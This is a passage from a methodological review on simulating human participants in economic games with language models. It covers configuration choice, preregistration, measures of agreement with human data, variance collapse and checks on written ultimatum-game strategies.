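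Each rule can bias the result. If a model refuses mostly when it would otherwise exploit someone, repeating the question removes exploitative choices from the data and raises the cooperation rate. Counting failures as defection lowers it. If 10% of replies are invalid and the rest cooperate 60% of the time, the recorded rate is 54%. Han and colleagues limited this bias by requiring that the fallback be used in no more than 2% of decisions, so it could lower a cooperation rate by at most 2 points. A researcher can also calculate the result twice, counting every invalid answer first as cooperation and then as defection. If the conclusion is the same both times, it doesn't depend on the rule. The share of invalid answers still belongs in the results, because a model that fails to answer a tenth of the time is a worse substitute for people.

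### Analytic flexibility: 252 versions of one simulation

Even with only two options each, these eight choices allow 256 versions of an experiment. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models to simulate human data*, measured how such choices affect a comparison with people. The study used questionnaires, not games. The human data came from 85 people who had completed a six-item scale on the belief that people get what they deserve and a two-item scale on gut feelings towards African-Americans and European-Americans.

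Cummins simulated all 85 people in 252 configurations. Each configuration used one of nine models (from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 mini, and two open models) at one of several temperatures or levels of reasoning effort, gave it one of three amounts of demographic information, and presented the items all together, one scale at a time or one by one. He compared each configuration with the human data in three ways.

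Cummins first checked whether the simulation ranked the participants correctly. The rank correlation between simulated and real scores ranged from −0.24 to 0.40 on the just-world scale and from −0.29 to 0.22 on the gut-feelings scale. Cummins then measured the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and human distributions, with scores rescaled to the range of each scale. To estimate how much distance chance alone would produce, Cummins repeatedly split the human data into random halves and measured the distance between them. The halves differed by an average of 0.05 on the just-world scale and 0.03 on the gut-feelings scale, while the simulations differed from the human data by an average of 0.19 and 0.07.

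The third was the correlation between the two scales, which was 0.26 in people. In the simulations, it ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. One configuration of GPT-3.5 gave 0.24 at a temperature of 1, but −0.18 at 1.5 and 0.00 at 0.5. Random sampling does not explain the whole range, because the configurations at temperature 0 spanned it too. No configuration was best overall, because those that ranked people better on the just-world scale tended to be slightly worse at estimating the correlation between the scales.

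On this third measure, however, an average configuration does about as well as a second human sample. The correlations in two random halves of the human data typically differed by 0.24, and a simulation was typically off by 0.26. The two are so close because the human correlation is very uncertain with only 85 people. But in 99.7% of the splits, at least one configuration came closer than the other half of the humans did, so a researcher who tried them all and reported the best could almost always say that the model predicts people better than other people do.

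Cummins also reran a study by Argyle and colleagues (2023), which had used GPT-3 to reproduce the associations between items in a US election survey. The rerun used data from 500 respondents and tested 66 configurations, 53 of which produced enough usable answers. Agreement with the human pattern ranged from r = 0.23 to r = 0.84 across those 53, compared with r = 0.72 in the original simulation.

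Cummins warns against assuming that these results apply to simulations of interacting agents, where the researcher has different choices to make. The numbers and any ranking of configurations don't carry over, but there is the same danger of choosing among many defensible configurations after seeing the results. The experiments by Han and by Ye and their colleagues show that configurations matter at least as much in games, where the researcher must also make choices about opponents and memory that a questionnaire doesn't involve.

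### A protocol against selective reporting

If 20 configurations each have an independent 5% chance of passing a test by luck, at least one will pass 64% of the time. The remedy is to write down the claim, the list of configurations, the number of runs and the rule for invalid answers. Preregistering this plan, which means depositing it with a public registry, lets others check it.

The list cannot include every choice, so Ye and colleagues suggest starting with those closest to the claim, using several variants of each, and testing more than one family of models before generalizing about models. They also separate changes that should affect the result from those that should not. People may well respond to a game described in moral terms, so if a model does too, this limits the claim to one framing. But no theory predicts that cooperation depends on whether a prompt uses bullet points, so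 if the result changes with such formatting, Ye and colleagues call the claim "implementation-sensitive".

A researcher who still wants to choose the best configuration needs separate data for this. Cummins tried it by splitting the people in half. On the two scales, the configuration that did best on the first half almost matched people there (a correlation of 0.169, against 0.165 in people), but on the second half it gave −0.02, against 0.357 in people. On the election survey, with 500 people, the agreement fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. The tuning data must therefore be large enough that the best configuration is unlikely to have come out on top by luck.

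Tuning on some people and testing on others shows whether a configuration works for other people in the same experiment. To claim that it works in other games, the researcher has to tune on some games and test on others, as Manning and Horton did. For the claim about ultimatum and dictator offers, the researcher could tune on the trust game and the public goods game. Suppose the plan lists twelve configurations: three layouts, two wordings, and either no personas or 400 different ones. The researcher picks the one that comes closest to people in the tuning games, then runs all twelve on the ultimatum and dictator games. Only the configuration picked beforehand is used to judge the claim. The report also includes the other eleven, even any that failed to produce usable answers, so that readers can see how much the result depended on the choice.

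The researcher should save the settings, the raw replies and the dates of the runs, as well as the prompt and model version already covered by the claim. Providers update models, sometimes under the same name, and Lin warns that a study that spans an update may compare two different systems without anyone noticing. Running the ultimatum and dictator games in random order over the same few days keeps the effect of an update from being mistaken for a difference between the games.

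## Choosing a measure of agreement

The claim about ultimatum and dictator offers depends on one number, the difference between two averages. A claim about the spread of offers, or about what particular people will choose, needs a different measure. Some measures compare effects, meaning how people's choices change when the researcher changes the game. Others compare the distribution of choices within one version of the game, or individual people's choices one by one.

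### Direction and significance of an effect

The simplest test is whether the simulated effect has the same direction as the human one and whether both are statistically significant. It requires only the published result. But significance depends on sample size as well as effect size, and a researcher can run thousands of simulated participants. With enough of them, a difference of a tenth of a token becomes significant, so the simulated sample should be about as large as the human one.

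Studies that count reproduced effects also need to count false alarms, as Cui and colleagues' replication showed. Even the model with the fewest false alarms produced significant results for 68% of the effects that were not significant in people. The models also reproduced a smaller share of interactions (cases where one factor changes the effect of another) than of main effects, at only 46% to 63%.

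A model can even pass a significance test without responding to the incentives. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) tested 11 models on nine experiments from operations management, the study of decisions about stock, supply and pricing. The models, all now old, were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and versions of Llama and Qwen. In one experiment, a shopkeeper orders stock before knowing demand, which is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. Unsold units are worthless. If a unit costs 3 and sells for 12, the order with the highest average profit is 225. If it costs 9, that order is 75. People order too few in the first case and too many in the second. The paper counted a model as reproducing this pattern if its average order was significantly below 225 in the first case and significantly above 75 in the second.

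Nine of the 11 models passed both tests. One of them, Qwen-32B, ordered 150 units on average in the first case and 146 in the second, so its orders hardly changed when the cost tripled. A program that ordered 150 every time would also pass. These tests don't distinguish a human bias from a failure to account for the cost, but comparing the two averages directly would.

### Size of an effect

For a single experiment, researchers can subtract the human effect from the simulated one and give a confidence interval for the difference, as in the claim about bargaining offers. When a project covers many effects, researchers often report the correlation between the simulated and human effects instead.

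The best-known correlation of this kind is 0.85, between GPT-4's predictions and 476 effects from 70 survey experiments in the United States. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues reported it in the 2024 preprint of *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, later published in *Nature* (2026). The figure is easily misattributed to Cui and colleagues, whose headline results are replication rates. Ashokkumar and colleagues also found that predictions can remain accurate for studies published after a model's training data ends, so memorization is unlikely to explain all of the agreement. However, most of their experiments did not involve players who respond to one another.

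A correlation also ignores errors of scale. Suppose people show effects of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 in three experiments and a model shows 0.4, 1.2 and 2.0. The correlation is a perfect 1, although the model doubles every effect. Lin's concordance correlation coefficient takes such errors into account:

1 − MSE / V

Here MSE is the mean squared difference between the simulated and human effects. V is what the MSE would be if the two sets of effects kept their averages and spreads but were uncorrelated. In this example the MSE is 0.47 and V is 0.89, so the coefficient is only 0.48.

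### HumanStudy-Bench

Liu and colleagues use this coefficient as one of the two scores in HumanStudy-Bench. Four of the benchmark's 12 studies are strategic: the beauty contest, the prisoner's dilemma, ultimatum and dictator bargaining, and the trust game. The scores cover 45 hypotheses that later human research supports, at least in a related form. Liu and colleagues tested ten models under four conditions: no participant description, a bare instruction to act as a human participant, demographic details, and a full life story. Most of the models are small or cheap, such as GPT-5 Nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

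The other score, the Probability Alignment Score (PAS), measures whether the human and simulated data support the same conclusion. It starts from a Bayes factor Λ, which is how many times more probable the data are if there is an effect than if there is none. If both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the probability of an effect is

π = Λ / (1 + Λ)

Liu and colleagues calculate this probability from the human data (π_h) and from the simulated data (π_a). The score is the probability that the two conclusions agree:

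PAS = π_h π_a + (1 − π_h)(1 − π_a)

If the human data make an effect 95% probable, the score is 0.86 when the simulated data make it 90% probable and 0.14 when they make it 10% probable. If the human data are uninformative (π_h = 0.5), the score is 0.5 whatever the simulated data show. Most hypotheses also predict a direction. For these, the score multiplies the human and simulated probabilities of a positive effect, a negative effect and no effect, then adds the three products. If the human data make all three outcomes equally probable, the score is always 1/3.

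Across the 40 combinations of model and description, the average PAS ranged from 0.36 to 0.59. These averages are close to 0.5 because the models clearly agreed with people on some tests and clearly disagreed on others, not because the tests were uninformative. A quarter of the individual tests scored above 0.9, and 31% scored below 0.1. When the human data showed an effect in one direction, half of the simulated results showed no effect or an effect in the opposite direction.

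The models did worse on effect sizes. The best concordance coefficient was 0.292, for GPT-5 Nano with the bare instruction to act as a participant. Its effects had about the right average and spread, but their correlation with the human effects was only about 0.30, so it often showed large effects where people showed small ones, and vice versa. Even among simulated effects in the right direction, 54% were less than half or more than twice the human value, and overestimates were more common than underestimates. In one study, for example, 82% of people judged a harmful side effect of a chairman's decision to be intentional, and 23% judged a helpful one to be intentional. The median simulated results were 95.7% and 0%.

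For comparison, Liu and colleagues simulated repeating every human study at its original sample size, assuming the published effects are exactly right. These repetitions scored 0.848 on PAS and 0.972 on effect sizes. The 0.972 is probably too high a target for models, since published effects often shrink when other researchers repeat the experiment. Real human replications would score lower, though they seem very unlikely to score as low as 0.292.

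Agreement averaged 0.18 PAS points lower on the strategic studies than on the social psychology studies. Richer descriptions of the participants did not reliably raise agreement. The bare instruction to act as a participant noticeably raised agreement for 15 hypotheses and lowered it for 15 others. Adding demographic details raised the average score by 0.034, but this improvement could disappear with a different selection of studies. Adding a life story made almost no difference on average.

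### Comparing whole distributions: a worked example

All the measures so far compare effects or averages, so they ignore how choices vary within one version of a game. Suppose the players in a public goods game have 20 tokens each and may contribute 0, 10 or 20. Among people, 25% give 0, 50% give 10 and 25% give 20. Model A always gives 10. Model B gives 0 or 20 with equal chance. For comparison, a program picks one of the three amounts at random.

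| Measure | People compared with themselves | Model A | Model B | Random program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means (tokens) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wasserstein distance (tokens) | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence (bits) | 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Turing test wins, with ties split | 50% | 75% | 25% | 42% |
| Standard deviation (tokens) | 7.1 | 0 | 10 | 8.2 |

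The **difference of means** is zero in every column, so a researcher who looked only at averages would accept all three programs.

The **Wasserstein distance** is the average distance by which choices must move to turn one distribution into the other. To turn model A's choices into people's, we move a quarter of them from 10 tokens down to 0 and another quarter up to 20. Half of the choices move by 10 tokens, so the average is 5. For model B, we move half of the choices 10 tokens towards the middle, so the distance is also 5.

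The **Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance** is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For example, 25% of people give fewer than 10 tokens, but model A never does, so the gap is 0.25. The **Jensen–Shannon divergence** compares each distribution with a half-and-half mixture of the two. It is 0 bits if the two distributions are identical and 1 bit if they have no choices in common.

Neither measure accounts for how far apart the choices are. If every person gave 10 tokens, a model that always gave 11 and a model that always gave 20 would both have the maximum score of 1. Their Wasserstein distances would be 1 token and 10 tokens. The Wasserstein distance is therefore better for amounts of money, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence suits options with no natural order, such as possible partners.

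The standard deviations distinguish model A from model B, but none of the three distances does, because a distance does not show whether choices vary too little or too much. The two errors can also cancel out. If half the simulated participants were copies of model A and half were copies of model B, the group would match the human distribution exactly.

### Likelihood and the Turing test

The **likelihood** of the human choices is the probability that the model gives to what people actually did. Researchers usually take its logarithm and average over people. If the model gives probability q to a person's choice, the loss for that choice is −log₂ q bits, and a lower average loss means a better model. In the worked example, even a model that matches the human proportions exactly has an average loss of 1.5 bits, only slightly better than the random program's 1.58 bits.

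Models A and B both have an infinite log loss because each gives zero probability to choices that half of the people made. Researchers avoid this by mixing a small share of random choices into the distributions. With a share of 1%, the excess log loss over a perfect model (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is 2.6 bits for model A and 3.1 bits for model B. With 0.1%, it rises to 4.3 and 4.8 bits. Because the result depends heavily on the size of this correction, likelihood is a poor summary for models that never make some common human choices. However, it can also test predictions about individuals, using probabilities that take into account what each person did earlier.

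*A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans* (Mei et al., 2024) introduced a measure that uses no human judge. The researcher draws one choice from the model and one from a person and checks which is more common among people. In the worked example, model A always gives 10, the most common human choice. The person also gives 10 half of the time, which is a tie, and model A wins the rest. Counting each tie as half a win, model A scores 75%. Model B ties half of the time and otherwise loses, so it scores 25%. A person drawn against another person scores 50% on average.

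Some researchers count a tie as a failure to win, which changes the results to 50% for model A, 0% for model B and 25% for people. A win rate therefore can't be interpreted without the rule for ties and the human figure. Under either rule, a model gets the highest possible score by always making the most common human choice. The test measures whether a model's choices are typical of people, but the members of a real group would very rarely all make typical choices. This scoring also explains how Mei and colleagues could find OpenAI's chat models hard to distinguish from people even though the models' answers varied far less.

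### The noise floor

In the worked example, two samples of 100 people each would have an average Wasserstein distance of about 1 token. This is the noise floor, and models A and B, at 5 tokens, are well above it. With 25 people in each sample, the noise floor rises to about 2 tokens. The random program, at 1.7, would then be hard to distinguish from a second group of people.

Besides Cummins's random split halves, there are at least two ways to estimate the noise floor from real data. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) used bootstrapping in *BehaviorBench*, a benchmark of 12 behavioural tasks. They drew a new sample of the same size from the observed choices, with replacement, measured its distance from the original sample, and averaged the distances over 1,000 repetitions. Zhang and colleagues compared human samples that different research groups had collected separately. Separate samples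 are the best option where they exist, because the distance between them includes real differences between laboratories' participants.

Split halves and bootstrapping give different answers. With n people, the typical distance between two new samples of that size is proportional to

√(1/n + 1/n) = √(2/n)

Each half has n/2 people, so the distance between halves is proportional to √(4/n), which is about 1.4 times the distance expected between two full samples of n people. A bootstrapped sample varies around the observed data, which stay fixed, so its distance from them is proportional to √(1/n), which is about 1.4 times too small. Split halves are therefore too lenient towards a model that has a full-sized sample, and bootstrapping is too strict.

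In BehaviorBench, the best model's distance from people on each task averaged 4.6 times the bootstrapped floor. If the simulated and human samples are the same size, the corrected figure is about 3.3. That is still a large gap, even though it uses the best model for each task.

### The ceiling from people's own consistency

The accuracy of predictions about individuals also has an upper limit, because people do not always repeat their own choices. Suppose someone contributes to the common pot in 70% of rounds, independently of what happened before. Without more information, a model can do no better than predict that she will always contribute, which is right in 70% of rounds.

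Researchers estimate the limit by testing the same people twice. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) built simulated participants from long interviews. On the General Social Survey, the simulated participants predicted the interviewees' answers 85% as accurately as the interviewees repeated their own answers two weeks later.

Such a ratio can exceed 100% even when nothing is wrong. The woman in the example makes the same choice in two rounds only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while the best prediction is right 70% of the time. The same is true of correlations. If people's answers on two occasions have a correlation of 0.64, a model that predicted each person's long-run average would have a correlation of 0.8 (the square root of 0.64) with their answers on a single occasion. A model that exceeds people's retest consistency does so by avoiding some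 of the noise in their answers, and doesn't necessarily contain more information about them than they have themselves.

### Variance collapse

Model A is an extreme case of variance collapse, where simulated choices cluster on a few values while human choices are spread out. In the operations-management experiments, Zhang and colleagues found large distances from the human distributions even for models that reproduced the human effects. They split the Wasserstein distance for Llama-70B, one of the better models, into a difference in averages and a difference in spread. The difference in spread accounted for more than 70% of the distance in four of the nine experiments. In the shopkeeper's problem, for example, people's orders covered a wide range while the models' orders clustered on a few values.

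To find out why, Zhang and colleagues had another language model grade Llama-70B's written reasoning. In many experiments, when simulated participants' reasoning justified repeating the same action, the spread of their choices tended to be further from people's. Human participants often react to the latest result even when this does not help them, for example by ordering more after a day of high demand. The link between reasoning and spread is suggestive, but it is a correlation and relies on one model's judgement of another's text. Asking Llama-70B to explain its reasoning before choosing mainly shifted its average choices and did little to bring their spread closer to people's.

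Newer models have the same problem. Huang and colleagues tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 2026, on survey answers and on records from MobLab, a company that runs economic games online and employs one of the researchers. They report standard deviations for six general-purpose models, which were between 53% and 70% of the human standard deviation, averaged over nine tasks. For Centaur-70B, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, the figure was 93%.

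The bunching can be extreme in single games. In the dictator game, 11 of the 20 models had exactly the same Wasserstein distance from people, 25.8% of the range. Such a match is unlikely unless all 11 gave the same answer in nearly every run.

Some loss of spread is expected when models predict individuals. If the information about each person explains only 9% of the variance in choices, the predictions with the smallest squared error have just 30% of the human standard deviation (the square root of 0.09). These predictions are good guesses about each person but simulate the group poorly because they vary too little. Several of the nine tasks include information about each person, so part of the missing spread may come from models giving their best guess. This cannot explain the dictator result, where the models had only the rules of the game.

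The conflict between the two aims also affects rankings. Of the 20 models, Claude Opus 4.6 came third at predicting individuals but ninth at matching distributions, while Centaur-70B came 18th on individuals and second on distributions. A benchmark that tests only one of the two would not show these differences. SimBench, for example, compares models only with group distributions. Hu and colleagues built it from 20 datasets on moral dilemmas, economic choices and psychological assessments.

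Models can describe human variation better than they reproduce it. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol directly for the distribution of first-round choices in the games, its average distance from people was 6.5% of the range, compared with 24.9% when they built the distribution from separate runs. The bootstrapped floor was 2.0%. A researcher who needs only the distribution may do better to ask for it directly, but this doesn't produce individual participants who could play a second round.

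### When distance and the Turing test disagree

The worked example suggests that a model with too little spread can win the Turing test while a more varied model is closer to people on the distance measure. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) reports this pattern in current models. It compares language models, including GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Haiku 5.5, with decision models, a new class of model that returns a probability for each option in a fixed list instead of writing text. The human data came from the games Mei and colleagues used: the dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games, and a game about risk.

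Saxena and colleagues tested each of the four leading decision models in two answer formats and compared every combination with ten versions of the language models, making 80 comparisons. The decision models were significantly closer to people in Wasserstein distance in 79 of them. The language models had significantly higher Turing test win rates in all 80, and several won more often than people do against other people. A researcher who chose the measure after seeing the results could therefore present either class of model as more human.

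The decision models' advantage in distance is less impressive when compared with a random baseline. Only five of the eight combinations of model and format were closer to people than a program that spread its answers evenly over the range, and by at most 2.4% of the range. The other three were further away, one by 7.2%. Human choices in some of these games are spread quite evenly, so a model can get a small distance by giving varied answers, even if it captures little about how people choose. The leading decision models did beat the random program on the Turing test, by 4 to 9 percentage points, which suggests that they capture something about which choices are common.

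The comparison also put the language models at a disadvantage. In the games, Saxena and colleagues ran each model 50 times on the same prompt without personas, so it had no differences between people to reproduce. The result therefore applies to language models in their default state. One of the researchers is affiliated with Google DeepMind, and Google provided credits for running its Gemini models. None of the decision models is Google's, and the Gemini models did worse on distance, so the main finding does not favour the company.

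Another weakness of win rates is that they can jump when the human sample changes slightly. If 34% of people give 10 tokens and 33% give 20, a model that always gives 10 beats everyone who gives 20. If a few people switch from 10 to 20, the model loses to everyone who gives 20. The Wasserstein distance hardly changes in this case.

### Matching the measure to the claim

Researchers should choose the main measure when they decide which claim to test, before running the simulation, and can report the other measures as secondary results. Any claim about a distribution needs at least one distance and the two standard deviations, because neither is enough alone.

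| Claim | Main measure | What to compare it with | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| An effect has the same direction as in people | Share of directions that agree, for real and null effects separately | A model that finds effects everywhere | Significance in a very large simulated sample |
| An effect has the same size | Gap between the two effects with a confidence interval; concordance coefficient for many effects | Human replications of the same experiment | Correlation alone |
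| The average choice is the same | Difference of means with a confidence interval | A tolerance fixed in advance | A difference that is merely "not significant" |
| Amounts vary as they do among people | Wasserstein distance and standard deviations | Noise floor and a random program | Turing test |
| People choose among unordered options in the same proportions | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Noise floor and a random program | Share of the most common choice |
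| The model's choices are typical of people | Turing test, with the rule for ties | Win rate of people against people | Treating a rate above the human one as better |
| The model predicts particular people | Likelihood or average error per person | People's retest consistency | A match between group distributions |
| Players respond to others as people do | Curves relating each choice to earlier choices by the group | The same curves in a second human sample | Any measure applied to one round at a time |

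## Checking the model's strategies for completeness and consistency

Besides comparing the choices players have already made, a researcher can ask each simulated participant to write down its strategy before the game, then check the strategy in three ways. A strategy is complete if it gives a move for every situation the player could face. It fits the persona if the planned moves suit the person described in the prompt. The player follows the strategy if it makes the planned moves in the game. For example, suppose a proposer whose persona is greedy plans to offer half the money in every round, whatever happens. This strategy is complete but does not fit the persona. If the proposer then offers a fifth, it has not followed the strategy either.

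None of the three checks needs human data, so they are easy to run. But a strategy can pass all of them even if hardly any person would use it.

### Writing a strategy that covers every case

In a single round of the ultimatum game, one number can describe a responder's whole strategy. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) includes a prompt that asks the model for the smallest part of $100 it would accept. That number determines the response to every offer, as long as the responder accepts everything above it. The Au and Gnau responders who rejected offers of more than half could not have described their strategies with a single minimum.

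Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior*, instead asked GPT-4 about every whole-dollar offer out of $10, ten times each. The model played either a human called Jerry or a Jerry who cares a lot about fairness. The researchers then trained one simulated responder on each persona's answers. The responder based on the plain persona rejected only offers below 20%, while the one based on the fair persona rejected uneven splits. This method covers every offer, but separate answers like these don't form one participant's plan.

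Complete plans get much longer when the game repeats. Suppose two players divide $1 five times, with offers in steps of 10 cents. Each round can end in 22 ways (11 possible offers, each accepted or rejected), so the number of situations in which the proposer might have to make an offer is

1 + 22 + 22² + 22³ + 22⁴ = 245,411

Nobody can list a move for each of these, so a practical strategy consists of rules that each cover many situations.

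*Constructing Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Romero and Rosokha, 2017) describes an interface that makes incomplete strategies impossible. Human participants wrote "if this, then that" rules, such as "if we both defected last time, defect". They also had to give a rule for the first round and a default for when no other rule applied. If several rules applied, the longest one determined the move. A researcher can ask a model for rules in the same format. A program can then check that the first-round rule and the default are there, and compare every later move the model makes with those rules.

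Plans written in free text need more careful checking. The table shows two proposer strategies from *Simulating Strategic Reasoning* (Sreedhar and Chilton, 2024). GPT models wrote them for five rounds of the ultimatum game, with $1 to split in each round.

| Situation | Fair proposer (complete) | Greedy proposer (incomplete) |
|---|---|---|
| First round | Offer $0.50 | Offer $0.10 |
| Last offer rejected | Offer $0.10 more | Offer a little more, such as $0.05, up to some limit |
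| Last offer accepted | Offer $0.50 again | No rule |
| Several offers accepted in a row | Offer $0.40 | No rule |

Even the complete strategy is vague, because "several" is undefined. In the game, the model lowered its offer after three acceptances. The obvious way to fill the gap in the greedy strategy is to repeat the offer that worked or try a lower one. The model may therefore have written the plan poorly, and it might still have played sensibly.

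Written strategies are worth this trouble because play reveals only part of a plan. Some of Romero and Rosokha's participants had rules for defecting after several rounds of mutual cooperation. These rules rarely applied, and the usual method of estimating strategies from choices can miss them. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) reports a similar problem in a game where two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game by taking the larger share of a growing pot. When people simply played, their moves identified a single strategy in only 63% of cases, because the game often ended before a player's plan became clear.

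Writing a strategy could change how someone plays, though for people the effect usually seems small. Dal Bó and Frechette, in *Strategy choice in the infinitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, found a negligible effect, and Romero and Rosokha found no significant effect on cooperation. *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025) also reports no significant difference between planned and direct choices. In the centipede games, the average end point was 3.86 both when people played directly and when they planned every decision, and 4.00 when they gave a shortened plan. In the ultimatum game, however, responders who plan ahead accept less readily. These results don't show how writing a plan affects a model, so a researcher who uses written strategies should also run some simulated participants without them.

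### Sreedhar and Chilton's experiment

Sreedhar and Chilton applied all three checks to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long out of date. Each player had either a greedy or a fair persona, which gives four pairings. In one structure, a single model wrote both players' strategies and then simulated all five rounds. In the other, each player was a separate agent that wrote its own strategy and could not see the other's persona. They ran each pairing ten times with each structure and model, for a total of 160 runs.

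A run counted as human-like if the players' moves stayed within ranges informed by reviews of human experiments. In the first round, a fair proposer had to offer between $0.40 and $0.60, and a greedy one less than $0.50. A fair responder had to accept offers of $0.40 or more and reject lower ones, while a greedy responder had to demand more than $0.50. In later rounds, the players had to keep to their strategies but also adapt as people do. Proposers had to raise their offers after a rejection, and responders had to lower their demands if they had accepted nothing so far.

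| Structure | Judged human-like | Both strategies complete | Both fit the persona | Both complete and fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate agents, GPT-4 | 87.5% | 95% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Separate agents, GPT-3.5 | 82.5% | 90% | 85% | 80% |
| Single model, GPT-4 | 50% | 55% | 60% | 47.5% |
| Single model, GPT-3.5 | 42.5% | 65% | 80% | 55% |

The 87.5% for separate GPT-4 agents is 35 of 40 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 95%. For the single GPT-4 model, the interval is 35% to 65%. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between the structures, but it could easily explain the two-run difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 agents.

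With GPT-4, both the separate agents and the single model passed all ten runs with two fair players. With two greedy players, the separate agents passed eight of ten runs and the single model only one. The single GPT-3.5 model instead passed more runs with greedy pairs (six of ten) than with fair pairs (three of ten), which suggests that results for a single pairing don't generalize across models.

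Across all 160 runs, 37 proposer strategies were incomplete and none failed to match the persona, while 35 responder strategies failed to match it and only one was incomplete. Completeness is easier for responders because a minimum acceptable amount covers every offer, whereas a proposer has to plan separately for acceptance and rejection. Departures from the plan were less common, contributing to 14 of the 43 failed runs with a single model and none of the 12 failed runs with separate agents.

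### What "human-like" meant

Sreedhar and Chilton did not compare the simulated choices with a human distribution. Forty fair proposers would all have passed by offering exactly $0.50, although no human group is so uniform. An opening offer of $0.40 also counts as both fair and greedy, so a proposer that ignored its persona and always opened with $0.40 would never have failed this test. The lack of mismatches among proposers is therefore weak evidence that the models understood the personas.

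For greedy responders, the criterion conflicts with what people do. Sreedhar and Chilton report that people typically accept offers of 40% to 50%. As an example of a mismatch, they give a strategy that accepts offers above $0.40, lowers this threshold if offers stay low, and accepts almost anything in the last round. Many people would play this way, but it counted as an error for a greedy responder. The single GPT-4 model's score of one in ten for greedy pairs may partly reflect responders who were too much like ordinary people. If so, some of the gap between 87.5% and 50% may come from how literally the models took the word "greedy".

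The checks and the human-likeness test also agreed on most runs. If the results tables all count the same faults, 52 of the 160 runs contained a faulty strategy, and 49 of those failed the human-likeness test. Of the 108 runs with sound strategies, 102 passed. The two judgements were likely to agree because both used the same expectations about greedy and fair players, so their agreement is not strong evidence that sound strategies lead to human-like play. Only an independent comparison with human choices could show whether the checks predict how closely simulated participants match people.

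Sreedhar and Chilton also did not reject any strategies and have the model rewrite them. They found where the errors arose, but not whether correcting them would make the model play more like people.

In later work, *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran public goods games with separate GPT-4o mini agents and compared the results with published human averages. When players could hear one another's contributions, the agents gave about 60% of their money, up from 35%. The same change raises contributions by about 6 percentage points in human experiments, so the agents' response was in the right direction but about four times too large.

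In another test, the agents played five rounds of what they knew as either the "Teamwork Game" or the "Taxation Game". Contributions fell from 75% to 55% under the first name and rose from 30% to 45% under the second. Sreedhar and colleagues took this as a sign that the effect of the name fades, as it does for people in other games. But the average over both groups barely moved, from 52.5% to 50%, while human contributions normally decline from round to round. (The agents carried their earnings into the next round, which may account for part of the difference.)

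### A check that makes the match worse

A check on personas can do harm when the persona is an exaggeration. Suppose a researcher runs 40 simulated responders with the persona "greedy", and 24 demand at least 60% of the money while 16 accept any offer of 40% or more. The 24 reject an even split, so the rejection rate is 60%. People almost always accept an even split, so the simulation already matches them poorly.

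The researcher now applies the persona check, decides that the 16 are not greedy enough, and drops them. This removes the only responders who behaved like people, so the rejection rate for an even split rises to 100% and the standard deviation of the minimum demands falls from 9.8 percentage points to zero. The result is the same if the researcher asks the model to rewrite the 16 strategies instead, and it does.

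The check also depends on one reading of the word "greedy". In a single round, a responder who wants as much money as possible should accept every offer above zero. In a repeated game, she may gain by rejecting early offers if this leads the proposer to raise later ones, but in the last round there are no later offers to raise. A responder who demands a large share and one who takes whatever she can get could both be called greedy, yet they respond to a low offer in opposite ways. To know which strategy fits, a researcher needs data on how people with that trait play.

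### People are inconsistent too

The checks treat inconsistency as an error, but it is also common in the human data. In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* (Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, 2008), people played 14 two-player games with three actions per player and stated how likely they thought each of their opponent's actions was. On average, in almost half of the games, they did not choose the action that would pay best if their stated beliefs were right. Their beliefs showed deeper strategic thinking than their choices, as if they considered the opponent's incentives more carefully when asked about the opponent.

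How inconsistent people are depends on the game. In *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games*, Rey-Biel used ten games of the same size and found that players chose the best response to their stated beliefs 67.2% of the time. Someone choosing at random would do so about a third of the time. So people act on their beliefs to some extent, but even in the more favourable study they failed to in about one choice in three.

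Descriptions of strategies are no more reliable. In *Modeling Peoples Voting Behavior with Poll Information* (2019), participants in voting experiments did not always follow the strategies they described, and a different model of voting often predicted their choices better. In one of the experiments, 63% of those who answered said they had not changed strategy during the game, and 18% said they had. Participants gave these descriptions after the game, so faulty memory may explain some of the mismatch.

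How strict a consistency check should be depends on how reliably people follow their own plans. Suppose each person has an 85% chance of following their written plan in any round, independent of the other rounds. Over five rounds, about 44% of people (0.85⁵) would follow it every time. A check that requires perfect adherence would therefore reject more than half of them, and a simulated group that passed it would be more consistent than the human group.

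A better standard is the rate at which people follow their own strategies, which the researcher can measure by having people write a strategy and then play with the freedom to depart from it. In one stage of Romero and Rosokha's experiment, the program proposes the move that the player's rules prescribe, and the player may choose the other one. Some departures also matter more than others. *Identifying level-$k$ reasoning in repeated games* (2026), which asks people for both their strategies and their beliefs about other people's strategies, measures distances by the share of the payoff a player loses. On this scale, a departure that loses almost none of the payoff counts for less than one that loses half.

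### Whether models act on what they state

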